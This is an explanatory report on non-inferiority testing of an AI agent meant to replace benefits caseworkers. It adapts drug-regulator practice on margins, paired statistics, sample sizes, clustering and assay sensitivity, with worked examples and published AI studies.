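The European Medicines Agency considers the ideal trial to be one with three groups, taking the new drug, the old drug and a placebo, but acknowledges that the placebo group is often hard to justify ethically. An office evaluating an agent can use a no-skill rule in place of the placebo without putting anyone at risk, because it can calculate what the rule would have scored on the same past claims. It can therefore measure M1 directly instead of estimating it from old studies, and check whether the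 agent beats the rule. This takes a few lines of code, provided the reference standard covers every claim, including the refused ones.

The original 5-point margin is indefensible if nine in ten claims are valid. The caseworkers, who are wrong on 10% of claims, then do no better than a clerk who approves everything, so M1 is zero and no margin on overall error can be justified. If 70% of claims are valid, approving everything is wrong on 30%. On 1,000 claims, the interval for the 20-point gap between the clerk and the caseworkers runs from roughly 17 to 23 points, so M1 is 17 points. Keeping half of that would give a margin of 8.5 points, which would allow nearly twice as many mistakes as now. The European agency warns about this kind of result. Claimants' representatives, if asked, might accept at most 2 extra mistakes per 100 claims. A 2-point margin keeps 88% of the caseworkers' contribution,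 and the agent with the interval up to 3.8 would fail.

The advice about the least effective accepted treatment also applies to agents. If the weakest caseworker the office is content to employ is wrong on 16% of claims, that person is still right 14 percentage points more often than a policy of approving every claim, and the margin should be much smaller than 14 points.

### Margins in published AI studies

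Few AI studies work through these steps, but some justify their margins in other ways. In *Non-inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm* (Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues, 2026), a program and nurses labelled traces of babies' heartbeats during labour, and panels of expert nurses accepted or rejected each label. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of deciding whether a program detects seizures in newborns as well as experts do. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a language model can replace people who label data.

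Two more papers apply the method to comparisons without a human baseline. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) compares less and more resource-intensive ways of scoring an image generator's output while it trains. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a detector of faked speech is equally accurate for different groups of speakers.

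| Task | Margin | Basis for the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening; ECG reading | 5 points | A round number |
| Reverse engineering | 1 rubric point of 7 | A round number |
| Fetal monitoring (Pardasani and colleagues) | 15 points | Another study's accuracy against experts was at least 85% |
| Seizure detection (Kljajic and colleagues) | Depends on the data | Disagreement among human experts |
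| Image generation (Chen and Pan) | 5.55 and 2.25 points on two benchmarks | Half of a measured gain, or twice the noise in a baseline score if that is larger |
| Faked speech (Müller and colleagues) | 2 points either way | Tighter than the margins of three unrelated drug trials |
| Data labelling (Calderon and colleagues) | Chosen by the researcher | The model is cheaper than people |

A 5-point margin on sensitivity in ECG reading lets the program miss up to 5 more of every 100 heart attacks than the clinicians do. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the patients it misses, which a round number like 5 doesn't reflect. A one-point margin on a rubric is even harder to judge. If beginners scored 3 out of 7 and experts scored 5, one point would be half the difference between them.

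Pardasani and colleagues got their 15-point margin for fetal monitoring by subtracting another study's 85% accuracy from 100%. That 85% describes how closely an earlier method matched experts on one measurement, the baby's baseline heart rate. It does not establish how much worse than a nurse a program may be, and they applied it to seven different measurements.

The published figures also allow a check of the margin against a no-skill rule. Two of the measurements are the presence of decelerations and of accelerations, which are temporary dips and rises in the heart rate. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that 152 of the 784 traces scored for decelerations contained one. A program that always answered "none" would have been right on the other 632, or 80.6%. The panels also accepted the nurses' answers on 80.6% of the traces. M1 for this measure is therefore zero, although the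 nurses caught 91% of the decelerations and the program would have caught none.

For accelerations, always answering "present" would have been right on 84% of traces, while the nurses were right on 92.9%. M1 is therefore about 9 points, well below the 15-point margin, and both constant answers would have passed. On contraction frequency, the panels accepted only 43% of the nurses' readings, so a 15-point margin would let the agent's acceptance rate be about a third lower than theirs.

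**Human disagreement.** It seems fair to let a program differ from experts by as much as they differ from one another. Kljajic and colleagues tried nine tests of expert-level performance, most of them based on some version of this idea. They simulated 116 panels of 30 raters, some accurate and the rest deliberately poor, and checked which raters each test passed. One type of test treats each expert in turn as correct, measures how far apart the other experts score, and uses the widest gap as the margin. It passed nearly all the poor raters, because one careless expert widens the margin for everybody.

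Under the best of the nine criteria, the program takes each expert's place in turn, and the panel's average agreement may fall by no more than the statistical uncertainty in the experts' own agreement. This criterion separated good raters from poor ones almost perfectly. A seizure detector from 2019 failed it, although the detector had passed an earlier validation that used another non-inferiority criterion. The criterion doesn't account for how much harm a missed seizure does. It also becomes stricter as recordings accumulate, so the tolerance depends partly on the size of the study.

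**Noise.** Chen and Pan require their margin to be at least twice the standard error of the untrained model's score. Müller and colleagues argue that their 2-point margin is strict because random halves of a smaller sample can differ by more than that by chance. Estimating the noise helps in planning a study, since no study can confirm a difference smaller than its own uncertainty. But noise is a poor justification for a margin, because a less precise measurement would then allow a worse agent.

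**Half of a measured effect.** Chen and Pan set their margin at half the gain that an expensive external judge brings over training with no external judge. Of the reasons in the table, this is closest to the drug regulators' logic, except that they used the estimated gain rather than the cautious end of its interval.

The choice of "placebo" is a more serious weakness. The placebo was training without an external judge, which made the image generator worse than it had been before training. On one benchmark the untouched model scored 76.9, the model trained without a judge 74.5, and the model trained with the expensive judge 79.0. The margin was half the gap between the last two, or 2.25 points. But the expensive judge improved on the untouched model by only 2.1 points, so a cheaper method could lose all of that improvement and still fall within the margin. For the same reason, the benefits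 office should measure its staff against the best no-skill rule.

Müller and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes the detector, defended their margin by comparing it with the margins of 3.5, 8 and 12 points used in trials of treatments for blood clots, childhood pneumonia and HIV. But the pneumonia margin reflects how bad it is for a child to need a repeat course of antibiotics, which has no bearing on how often a fraud detector may fail. A margin can therefore be stricter than those in the drug trials and still be too loose for this use.

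### May a cheaper agent make more mistakes?

The last row of the table raises the question of whether a large saving can justify more errors, which matters more for agents than for most drugs.

Calderon and colleagues build this trade into their test. They compare how often the model's labels match the other annotators at least as well as a given person's do, and how often the reverse is true. They then subtract an allowance, $\varepsilon$, from the person's score because human labels take more money and effort. With an allowance of 0.1, a model that scores 0.80 can win against a person who scores 0.88, given enough examples. Their paper describes this as an advantage for the model once cost is taken into account, which is fair only if readers notice the condition about cost.

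Drug regulators are more guarded. Fleming (2007) accepts that a new treatment may offer useful advantages, but holds that researchers must still show it is not unacceptably less effective. The FDA allows a larger M2 if the new drug has been shown to have an important advantage, such as better safety. It is also more flexible where treatment failure is reversible. The European Medicines Agency does not accept an assumed advantage as grounds for a wider margin when a trial is being planned. It wants researchers to test the advantage as a separate goal and weigh it against any loss of effect once the results are in.

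Both regulators accept that a real advantage can outweigh a modest loss, and both want evidence of the advantage. They disagree about whether to allow for it when setting the margin or to weigh it openly against the loss afterwards. An agent's savings are often easy to demonstrate, which removes the objection that they are merely assumed.

An office can set the margin by comparing the money the agent saves with the cost of its extra mistakes. If the agent saves £15 per claim and each extra mistake costs £400 to put right, the saving covers up to $15/400 = 3.75$ extra mistakes per 100 claims. The result depends on whose costs are counted. If the cost is instead the £1,500 that a wrongly refused claimant loses after falling behind on rent, the break-even point drops to 1 extra mistake per 100. Since claimants bear most of the loss, an office that counts only its own costs will set too generous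 a margin. The margin is much easier to set when the agent replaces people who label data for a research team, because the team that saves the money also suffers from the bad labels.

A low price also cannot justify a margin larger than M1, because approving every claim is cheaper than using any agent. If the office is willing to give up its staff's whole contribution to save money, it has decided to stop checking claims. That may be the right decision, but the office would then need neither an agent nor a test of one.

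On balance, the European approach is better suited to replacing staff. The office should base the margin on how mistakes harm the people affected, report the saving separately, and let whoever is accountable decide whether the saving justifies the harm. If the margin was widened because of cost, the test report should give the margin both with and without that adjustment.

### Percentage points or ratios

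A margin can be a difference, such as 5 percentage points, or a ratio, such as 1.5 times as many errors. These two margins set the same limit only when staff are wrong on 10% of claims, in which case the agent may be wrong on up to 15%. If staff are wrong on 2%, the agent may be wrong on up to 7% under the difference but only 3% under the ratio.

The FDA moved from differences to ratios for clot-dissolving drugs. Death rates in the placebo groups of the old trials had been falling, so the same proportional benefit saved fewer lives per 100 patients, and an M1 of 2.1 points was no longer safe. For a later drug, tenecteplase, the comparator was alteplase, which cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the risk on placebo. M1 was thus a reduction of 0.22, and keeping half of it meant that the new drug's risk could be at most 0.89 of the placebo risk. The margin was the ratio of the two:

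$$\frac{0.89}{0.78} = 1.14$$

For tenecteplase to count as non-inferior to alteplase, its death rate could be at most 1.14 times as high. In the trial, the upper end of the confidence interval for that ratio was 1.104, and regulators approved the drug.

A fixed limit on the difference in error rates becomes lenient when errors are rare. In the faked-speech study, the detector was wrong on 2.3% of recordings by speakers from the western United States and 1.3% of those by speakers from the east. The error rate was about three-quarters higher for western speakers, yet the two groups counted as equivalent because the interval for the difference stayed within 2 percentage points.

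Ratio margins can also be too loose. A 5% relative margin on accuracy lets an agent fall from 99% to about 94%, which is about six times as many errors, while the same margin on errors lets the error rate rise only from 1% to 1.05%. A ratio can exceed M1 when staff are often wrong. If staff err on 40% of cases and the best no-skill rule errs on 50%, a ratio of 1.5 lets the agent err on 60%, which is worse than using no judgement at all.

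An office should set its margins on a quantity that is likely to stay stable when the cases change. If its share of fraudulent claims varies from month to month, its staff's sensitivity will probably vary less than their overall error rate, so it should set margins on sensitivity. Where errors are rare and serious, the office can require the agent to meet both a difference margin and a ratio margin.

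### When no margin is defensible

Sometimes these steps don't produce a usable margin. The FDA lists several such cases: the comparator's benefit is so small that the trial would be impossibly large, the benefit varies too much from study to study, nobody knows how untreated patients would fare, or medical practice has changed too much for old results to apply. It contrasts a disease that clears up in 10–20% of patients without treatment and 70–80% with it, where a margin is possible, with one where the figures are 40% and 55%. If those figures come only from historical experience, a different definition of the disease could easily explain the 15-point gap.

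An office is in the second position if its staff barely outperform a no-skill rule. The European Medicines Agency says that choosing a margin to fit the number of available cases is bad practice, and that researchers should instead admit they cannot demonstrate non-inferiority. The FDA's convention of preserving half of the control drug's effect is itself partly based on feasibility, so the line between a practical margin and an arbitrary one is not always clear. But feasibility is a weaker excuse in studies of agents than in drug trials, because running an agent on another 50,000 old claims costs little and staff decisions on those claims already exist. The study is limited by the careful review needed to establish the right answers.

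The office can still require the agent to be better than the staff, which needs no margin, and check that the agent also beats the no-skill rule. Or it can use a different measure, because staff who add 0.5 points to overall accuracy may add 60 points to fraud detection, which leaves plenty of room for a margin.

An office can also borrow two study designs that the FDA suggests for drugs. In an *add-on* study, patients take the new drug or a placebo on top of their existing treatment. An office can similarly compare staff who have the agent's help with staff who do not. The other design studies patients for whom no effective treatment exists. An office may have a similar group of cases, such as small claims that it pays without review. An agent that handles these claims better than approving them all is an improvement, however well caseworkers would have handled them.

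## How is the test calculated, and how many cases does it need?

Once the benefits office has fixed its margin, the test result depends on the upper end of the confidence interval for the agent's excess error, which was 3.8 points for the 1,000 claims. The calculation is short, but its result changes if the office ignores that the agent and the caseworkers decided the same claims. The result is also too optimistic if only a handful of caseworkers made the human decisions.

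### The claims example, step by step

Each of the 1,000 claims falls into one of four groups.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff right | 825 | 75 |
| Staff wrong | 60 | 40 |

The staff were wrong on 60 + 40 = 100 claims and the agent on 75 + 40 = 115. Both were right or both were wrong on 865 claims, so the whole difference comes from the other 135, which statisticians call *discordant pairs*.

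1. The difference is (75 − 60)/1,000 = 0.015, or 1.5 points.
2. The standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{135 - 15^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.0116$$

3. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.3 points, on either side of the difference. It runs from −0.8 to 3.8 points.

Suppose instead that the staff and the agent had decided two separate sets of 1,000 claims, with the same error rates. The standard error would then be

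$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{1000} + \frac{0.115 \times 0.885}{1000}} \approx 0.0138$$

and the upper end would be 4.2 points. With a margin of 4 points, the agent passes on the paired calculation and fails on the unpaired one.

Pairing helps because some claims are hard for everyone. If the two sides' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 12 claims, and here both were wrong on 40. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the limits for the share of discordant results. With these error rates, it can be as low as 1.5%, if the agent repeats every staff error, and as high as 19.2%, if the errors are unrelated. At 19.2%, pairing gains nothing. The office's share was 13.5%. (In use, shared errors are less welcome, since a caseworker who checks the agent's work will miss them too.)

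A paired study can also save a lot of reviewing. When the only choices are to approve or refuse, the staff and the agent disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The reviewers could therefore have checked only the 135 disagreements, and not the other 865 claims, without changing the interval. They would still need to review a sample of the rest to estimate how often the staff are wrong and how many frauds each side misses.

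### Standard methods

The calculation above gives a *Wald interval*, which estimates the standard error from the observed counts. It is unreliable when there are few discordant pairs. If the two sides agreed on all 50 claims in a test, the interval would have zero width, even though 50 claims leave some uncertainty about the true difference.

According to *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025), the standard methods for paired yes-or-no data are a test by Nam and a matching interval by Tango. Nam's test calculates the standard error assuming that the true difference equals the margin. With a margin of zero, it becomes McNemar's test, the usual test for a difference in paired data. In the claims example, the upper end of Tango's interval is also 3.8. *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals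 and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021) discusses two alternatives, Newcombe's intervals and the Bonett–Price adjustment, which adds one to each discordant count before calculating a Wald interval.

The choice of method can also matter for separate groups. *Exact-corrected confidence interval for risk difference in noninferiority binomial trials* (2021) gives examples in which two common methods, Wald and Miettinen–Nurminen, could wrongly pass a treatment more often than the stated 2.5% of the time. In one published trial of shoulder positions for inserting a catheter, the Wald interval led to a different conclusion from the three other methods tried. The European Medicines Agency therefore wants researchers to name their method in advance.

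The test also needs a rule for missing decisions. Hengelbrock's team was working on a study in which neurologists assess each stroke patient twice in a day, once by video and once at the bedside. Nam's and Tango's methods drop any patient who has only one assessment. The team's alternative keeps these patients, which improves precision, but it assumes that whether an assessment is missing is unrelated to whether it would have been correct. That assumption is doubtful for an agent that crashes or times out on difficult claims. The office should count such claims as errors or, if a caseworker would pick them up in practice, score the caseworker's decision.

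### How many cases

A study's *power* is the probability that it will pass an agent that deserves to pass. For two separate groups, the number of cases needed in each is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\left[p_A(1-p_A) + p_H(1-p_H)\right]}{\left(M - (p_A - p_H)\right)^2}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_H$ are the true error rates and $M$ is the margin. For a one-sided 2.5% test, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96, and for 90% power, $z_\beta$ is 1.28, so the first term is about 10.5. The table assumes that the agent and the staff are equally good.

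| Error rate | Margin, in points | Cases per group | Expected errors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | about 760 | 76 |
| 10% | 1 | about 19,000 | 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | about 84,000 | 84 |

The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin one-fifth as wide takes 25 times as many cases. Drug trials can be fairly small partly because their margins are wide. *Analysis of two Binomial Proportions in Non-inferiority Confirmatory Trials* (2022) reports that margins of 10 to 15 points are common, and a 10-point margin needs about 190 patients per group when 10% of treatments fail.

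The required sample size also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent and the staff are equally good. If the agent is truly 1.5 points worse, a test with the 5-point margin needs about 1,650 claims per group instead of 760. With the 2-point margin that claimants might accept, the number rises from 4,700 to about 81,000. An office that expects its agent to be slightly worse has to include that difference in its sample size calculation, or its study will probably be inconclusive.

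In a paired study, the discordant share replaces the term in square brackets (minus a tiny correction when the two rates differ). If that share is 13.5% and the two sides are equally good, a 5-point margin requires about 570 claims, each decided by both sides. The office can estimate the discordant share beforehand by running the agent on a few hundred old claims that will not be used in the test. Adjusting the number of claims once the study is under way is riskier. The European Medicines Agency warns that this can substantially raise the risk of a false pass, even when the people making the adjustment cannot see which results belong to which side.

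A finer measure of performance can also make a study more precise. *ETA* (2026) tests a change to an agent's working loop on 155 tasks, and each version completed only 26 to 30 of them. The benchmark gives an agent that gets nine of ten actions right the same score as one that gets none right. *ETA* therefore counts individual correct actions, which gives 692 scored events. This measure suits a comparison of two versions of one agent, but it would give a high score to a case in which nine correct steps led to a claimant being wrongly refused.

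### Rare, grave errors

Suppose that on 0.1% of claims the staff wrongly stop all support to someone who is seriously ill. A margin of 0.05 percentage points would allow the agent one extra such error in every 2,000 claims. Testing against this margin takes about 84,000 claims per group, as the last row of the table shows.

The precision of such a study depends almost entirely on the number of errors it observes. Ruling out a 50% increase in any rare error takes about 84 errors per group, so a study of an error that happens once in 100,000 cases needs about 8.4 million cases per group.

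A small test with no grave errors is therefore weak evidence that an agent rarely makes them. If an agent makes no grave error in $n$ cases, the upper limit on its true rate is about $3.7/n$. After 1,000 claims without one, the agent's rate could still be 0.37%, nearly four times the staff's rate of 0.1%. As with fraud, even tripling a 0.1% rate of grave errors would add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate.

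The office can test fewer cases if it knows where grave errors happen. Suppose that only 2% of claims come from seriously ill people, and that the staff wrongly stop support in 5% of those. A sample of only these claims needs about 1,600 per group to rule out the same 50% increase. The sample does not cover grave errors in other claims, and the office needs a reliable way to identify the claims to include. Without one, it probably cannot show non-inferiority on these errors, and it should keep people deciding the claims where they could occur.

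### Few people, repeated runs and shared judges

The formulas so far treat every case as independent evidence about the agent and the staff. Cases often aren't independent, and ignoring this usually makes the interval too narrow.

**People.** The staff's 10% error rate is an average over people who differ in skill. Suppose that caseworkers' true error rates have a standard deviation of 4 points and that the office tests five caseworkers. The standard error of their average is $4/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.8$ points. Because five people give only a rough estimate of the spread, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the margin of error is 5 points. This error alone is as large as a 5-point non-inferiority margin, and testing each person on more claims does not reduce it. Testing 20 people reduces the margin of error to 1.9 points.

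*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested programs that detect bleeding in the brain against two human readers. The second reader caught significantly more bleeds than the first. One program was significantly worse than the second reader but not significantly different from the first, so the choice of reader could have changed the conclusion about that program.

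**Shared judges.** In the claims example, the interval from −0.8 to 3.8 applies only to the caseworkers who decided those claims. Suppose five caseworkers each decided 200 claims, with the same 4-point spread. If the office wants a conclusion about its caseworkers in general, the upper end rises to at least 5.7 points, and the agent fails. If 50 caseworkers had each decided 20 claims, the upper end would be about 4 points, and the agent would pass.

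Large studies have this problem too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared a program with the first of the two people who read each mammogram, for 115,973 women. It grouped the mammograms by reader when calculating the standard error. A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, grouped cases by the pair of readers who settled disagreements.

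A language-model agent may decide the same claim differently from one run to the next. If the office runs the agent once on each of 1,000 claims, the confidence interval already accounts for this variation. But repeated runs of a few tasks provide less information than the same number of separate tasks. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.48. At that level, five runs of one task provide about as much information as 1.7 separate tasks, and no number of runs provides more than about 2.1 tasks' worth. *Humans vs. Machines*, which compares agents with people at reverse engineering, accounts for repeated runs by adding the variance between an agent's runs to the variance between people.

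Tasks can also resemble one another. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested the side effects of agents' actions, used 201 tasks built from 47 templates and counted the templates as the independent units. An office whose sample contains many claims from one landlord's tenants should group those claims in the same way.

Researchers often handle this with a *clustered bootstrap*. They draw whole tasks or templates at random, with replacement, recalculate the difference, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. But resampling tasks can't capture everything that changes between occasions. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports running an unchanged agent twice on the same customer-service tasks, three days apart. The success rate did not change, but the interval for the difference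 ran from −7.0 to 7.3 points, so the agent would have failed a non-inferiority test against itself with a 5-point margin.

### Multi-reader, multi-case analysis

Radiologists have a standard design for studies in which both the people and the cases are samples. In a *multi-reader, multi-case* study, several people judge the same set of cases, so the analysis can separate the differences between people from the differences between cases. Suppose $R$ caseworkers decide the same $N$ claims, and the agent decides them too. The variance of the difference between the agent and the average caseworker is then

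$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{PC}^2}{RN}$$

Here $\sigma_P^2$ measures how much people's true error rates differ, and $\sigma_C^2$ measures how much the agent's disadvantage varies from claim to claim. The last term covers the remaining variation, such as one caseworker's difficulty with one kind of claim. Adding claims shrinks the second and third terms, but only adding people can shrink the first.

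Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, used data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two types of scan. They calculated how many patients a new study would need to detect a difference of 0.05 between the scans in the area under the ROC curve, with 80% power. A study with six radiologists would need 170 patients, and one with five would need 213. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

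They recommend at least four readers for generalising to other readers. A study with fewer can treat the readers as *fixed*, which requires fewer cases but supports conclusions only about those particular people. That is reasonable for an office that wants to replace exactly its five caseworkers, but not for a software company that tests its agent against five caseworkers and sells it to every benefits office in the country. Hillis and Schartz complain that researchers often don't report which choice they made.

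According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, these studies usually have 4 to 10 readers, with 25 to 100 cases that have the disease and 25 to 100 that don't. The two common methods of analysis are the Obuchowski-Rockette method and the Gallas method. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) uses this approach to compare a program with people. The researchers ran a pilot, used the FDA's iMRMC software to estimate how much the human scores varied, and then calculated which combinations of readers and cases would be enough.

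### What 15 tasks could not settle

*Stateful CARS* compared a customer-service agent with and without a guard that blocks tool calls likely to fail, so it had no human baseline. It used a non-inferiority margin of 0.10 on the average reward per task for all six variants, but its 15 tasks were too few for a conclusive test.

The six variants gave 90 pairs of runs, but each task appeared six times. The interval for the difference in reward ran from −0.089 to 0.089 when the researchers treated the 90 pairs as independent, and from −0.089 to 0.100 when they resampled whole tasks. A higher reward is better, so non-inferiority depends on the lower end of the interval, which was just inside the margin in both calculations.

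The pooled result would therefore have passed, but the researchers were right not to rely on it. It averages six variants, four of which failed on their own. Two variants with the same configuration changed the reward by −0.133 and +0.133, or two tasks out of 15 in each direction, while the margin is one and a half tasks. Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow with as few as 15 units to resample.

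### Two measures that must both pass

If the agent has to pass on both sensitivity and specificity, the office can test each at the usual 2.5% level. An agent that is unacceptable on either measure can pass only if the test of that measure goes wrong, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. But if each test has 90% power and the two are independent, a good agent passes both only 81% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires about 95% power on each test, which takes about 23% more cases.

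The rarer kind of case usually determines the size of the study. If the staff catch 60% of frauds, testing sensitivity with a 5-point margin takes about 2,000 frauds per group. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, each group needs about 100,000 claims to include that many. If the staff wrongly refuse 9% of honest claims, testing specificity with the same margin takes only about 700 honest claims per group.

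In the breast-screening study, only 2,001 of the 115,973 women had cancer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing a 5-point margin within a subgroup would take 150 to 200 cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Among women of mixed ethnicity, a subgroup of 1,132 with 21 cancers, the program failed on sensitivity, with an interval from −16 points to zero. In one subgroup defined by local deprivation, the program was 7 points ahead of the readers and still failed, because the interval began at −10.3. These results leave open whether the program is worse for these women.

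### Testing several agents

An office that tests many agents will eventually pass a bad one by luck. If it tests 20 agents whose true excess error is exactly at the margin, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 2.5% significance level by the number of agents. With 20 agents, the test then needs about three-quarters more cases for the same power.

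The Holm correction is less wasteful because it applies the full correction only to the strongest result, a slightly weaker one to the next strongest, and so on until a result fails. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses it across all 55 pairs of models it compares. *Humans vs. Machines* uses the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method for its 18 tests, which cover nine agents on two challenges each. That method limits the expected share of false passes among all passes. It suits a survey of many agents, where one mistake among several correct findings does little harm. An office that will install a single agent needs more protection. It can choose the best candidate on one set of claims and then test that agent once on new ones. The second test needs no correction, and an agent that was lucky in the first round keeps no advantage from it.

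### From non-inferiority to superiority

If an agent passes, the office may want to know whether it is better than the staff. Kelly and colleagues planned to test for superiority after a non-inferiority pass, with no further correction. This is valid because both claims come from the same interval. A false claim of either kind can occur only if the interval misses the true difference on the side that favours the agent, which happens at most 2.5% of the time.

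The European Medicines Agency still requires researchers to plan both tests in advance and to include them in a procedure that covers all the study's confirmatory tests. The agency is concerned that adding unplanned claims about secondary measures can raise the overall risk of a false claim.

Switching from superiority to non-inferiority is much harder to justify. If the office had set out to show that its agent was better than the staff, found an interval from −0.8 to 3.8, and then declared the agent non-inferior with a margin of 4 points, it would have chosen the margin to fit the result. The agency says that switching to non-inferiority after a trial has started is rarely acceptable, partly because researchers who planned a superiority trial have probably not set a suitable margin and may have chosen a comparator unsuitable for the new purpose.

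## How can a study miss a real difference?

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which claims the office tested, but not for flaws that make the agent and the caseworkers look more alike than they are. If reviewers mark the claims carelessly, or if most of the claims are easy, a bad agent can score close enough to good staff to pass. Assay sensitivity, a study's ability to detect a real difference, depends on avoiding such flaws, and a pass does not show that the office avoided them.

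### Why careless work helps a non-inferiority claim

If patients in a drug trial skip their pills, or doctors enrol people who don't have the disease, the two groups end up looking alike. A trial meant to show that the drug beats a placebo then fails, so its researchers have good reason to be careful. Researchers who want to show non-inferiority can benefit from the same mistakes, because they hope to find similar results. The FDA calls this a bias toward the alternative hypothesis and warns that researchers usually cannot correct for it afterwards.

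A trial that finds one treatment significantly better has also shown that it could detect a difference between the two, which a finding of non-inferiority does not show. Imprecise measurement still makes it harder for a new drug to pass a non-inferiority test, according to the FDA's guidance on choosing control groups, because it adds scatter and widens the confidence interval. A company seeking a non-inferiority result therefore still wants precise measurements, but it has much less reason to worry about mistakes that shrink the measured difference between the treatments.

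A standard safeguard in drug trials can hide a real difference. Trials usually analyse all patients in their randomly assigned groups, including those who never took the drug. This is cautious when the aim is to show a difference, but it can produce a false finding of non-inferiority. The benefits office would have the same problem if its agent passed a random half of its claims to a caseworker and the office scored every final decision as the agent's. A 6-point gap between the agent and caseworkers would appear as 3 points. The smaller figure would be accurate for the agent and caseworker together, but not for an agent that will later decide every claim alone.

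### When effective drugs fail to beat a placebo

Even well-run trials can lack assay sensitivity, and antidepressants are the standard example. Khin, Chen and colleagues collected 81 placebo-controlled trials with 21,611 patients that companies had submitted to the FDA over 25 years (*Exploratory Analyses of Efficacy Data From Major Depressive Disorder Trials*, 2011). They included only drugs that doctors widely accept as effective, at effective doses. The drug beat the placebo in 53% of the trials.

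Patients in these trials began with an average score of about 24 on a depression scale. In the American trials, those on a placebo improved by 8.0 points and those on a drug by 10.4, so most of the improvement would have happened without the drug. Larger trials did not succeed more often, so a shortage of patients does not seem to explain the failures.

Two treatments can look alike when neither beats a placebo, as happened in a trial of the herbal remedy St John's wort. *Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's wort) in major depressive disorder* (2002) reports on 340 patients who took the herb, the established drug sertraline or a placebo for eight weeks. The share who responded fully was 23.9% on the herb, 24.8% on sertraline and 31.9% on the placebo. Without the placebo group, a reader might have concluded that the herb works about as well as the drug. Neither treatment beat the placebo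 on the trial's two main measures. The paper suggests low assay sensitivity (a limited ability to detect real effects) as a possible reason, but notes that the herb showed no sign of benefit.

The FDA warns that non-inferiority trials may be uninformative for depression, anxiety and pain, among other conditions. They may also be uninformative in an office whose staff barely outperform a no-skill rule.

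### Six ways to lose a 6-point gap

Suppose the caseworkers are wrong on 10% of claims and the agent on 16%. The true gap is 6 points, so the agent should fail a test with a 5-point margin. The table shows what a study with one flaw would measure if it were large enough to make chance negligible. The figures are invented.

| Flaw | Staff errors | Agent errors | Gap, in points | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
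| None | 10% | 16% | 6 | |
| 10% of reference answers are wrong at random | 18% | 22.8% | 4.8 | Hides the difference |
| The sample has half as many hard claims as it should | 7.5% | 10.5% | 3 | Hides the difference |
| An automated grader is equally lenient to both | 16% | 19.6% | 3.6 | Hides the difference |
| The grader is more lenient to the agent | 16% | 14.8% | −1.2 | Favours the agent |
| Staff guess on a fifth of the claims | 18% | 16% | −2 | Favours the agent |
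| The agent has seen 30% of the claims with their answers | 10% | 11.2% | 1.2 | Favours the agent |

A flaw that only hides a difference cannot make the worse performer look better, so it cannot explain a result in which the agent makes significantly fewer errors than the staff. A flaw that favours the agent could still explain that result, because it can make a worse agent appear superior.

### Wrong reference answers

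When the decision is yes or no, a wrong reference answer turns an error into a correct decision and a correct decision into an error. If a decision maker's true error rate is $p$ and a share $e$ of the reference answers are wrong at random, then

$$\text{measured error rate} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

The first $e$ on the right adds the same amount to both error rates, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The measured gap is therefore the true gap times $1-2e$. If 10% of the answers are wrong, that factor is 0.8 and every gap shrinks by a fifth. Any agent whose true gap is below 6.25 points then passes the office's 5-point margin.

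Testing more claims makes this flaw more dangerous, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. The agent in the table would pass about 3% of the time with 1,000 claims in each group, about 20% of the time with 100,000, and more than 90% of the time with a million.

*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that random mistakes in classifying patients as responders or non-responders bias a trial towards finding no treatment effect. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* estimates the size of this problem for a superiority trial in which a program reads medical records to find out whether doctors discussed a patient's goals of care. If the program made no mistakes, a trial of 2,512 patients could detect a difference of 5.4 points. If it found 80% of the discussions and correctly ruled out 80% of the other records,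 the smallest detectable difference would rise to just under 10 points. In a non-inferiority trial with a 5-point margin, the same program would make a true loss of 5.4 points look like 3.2, so the new treatment could pass.

False positives can also hide a real difference when the margin is a ratio, especially if the outcome is rare. *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes* simulates trials in which a new vaccine may allow at most 1.25 times as many infections as the old one. In its lowest-risk setting, 2% of vaccinated children become infected. If the blood test wrongly reports an infection in 2% of uninfected children, the old vaccine's 2% infection rate appears to be 3.96%, and a new vaccine's 3% rate appears to be 4.94%. The new vaccine allows 1.5 times as many infections, but the measured ratio is just under the 1.25 limit.

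These calculations assume that the wrong answers occur at random. Reviewers who share the staff's habits, or an agent that learned from the reviewers, would bias the result towards one side.
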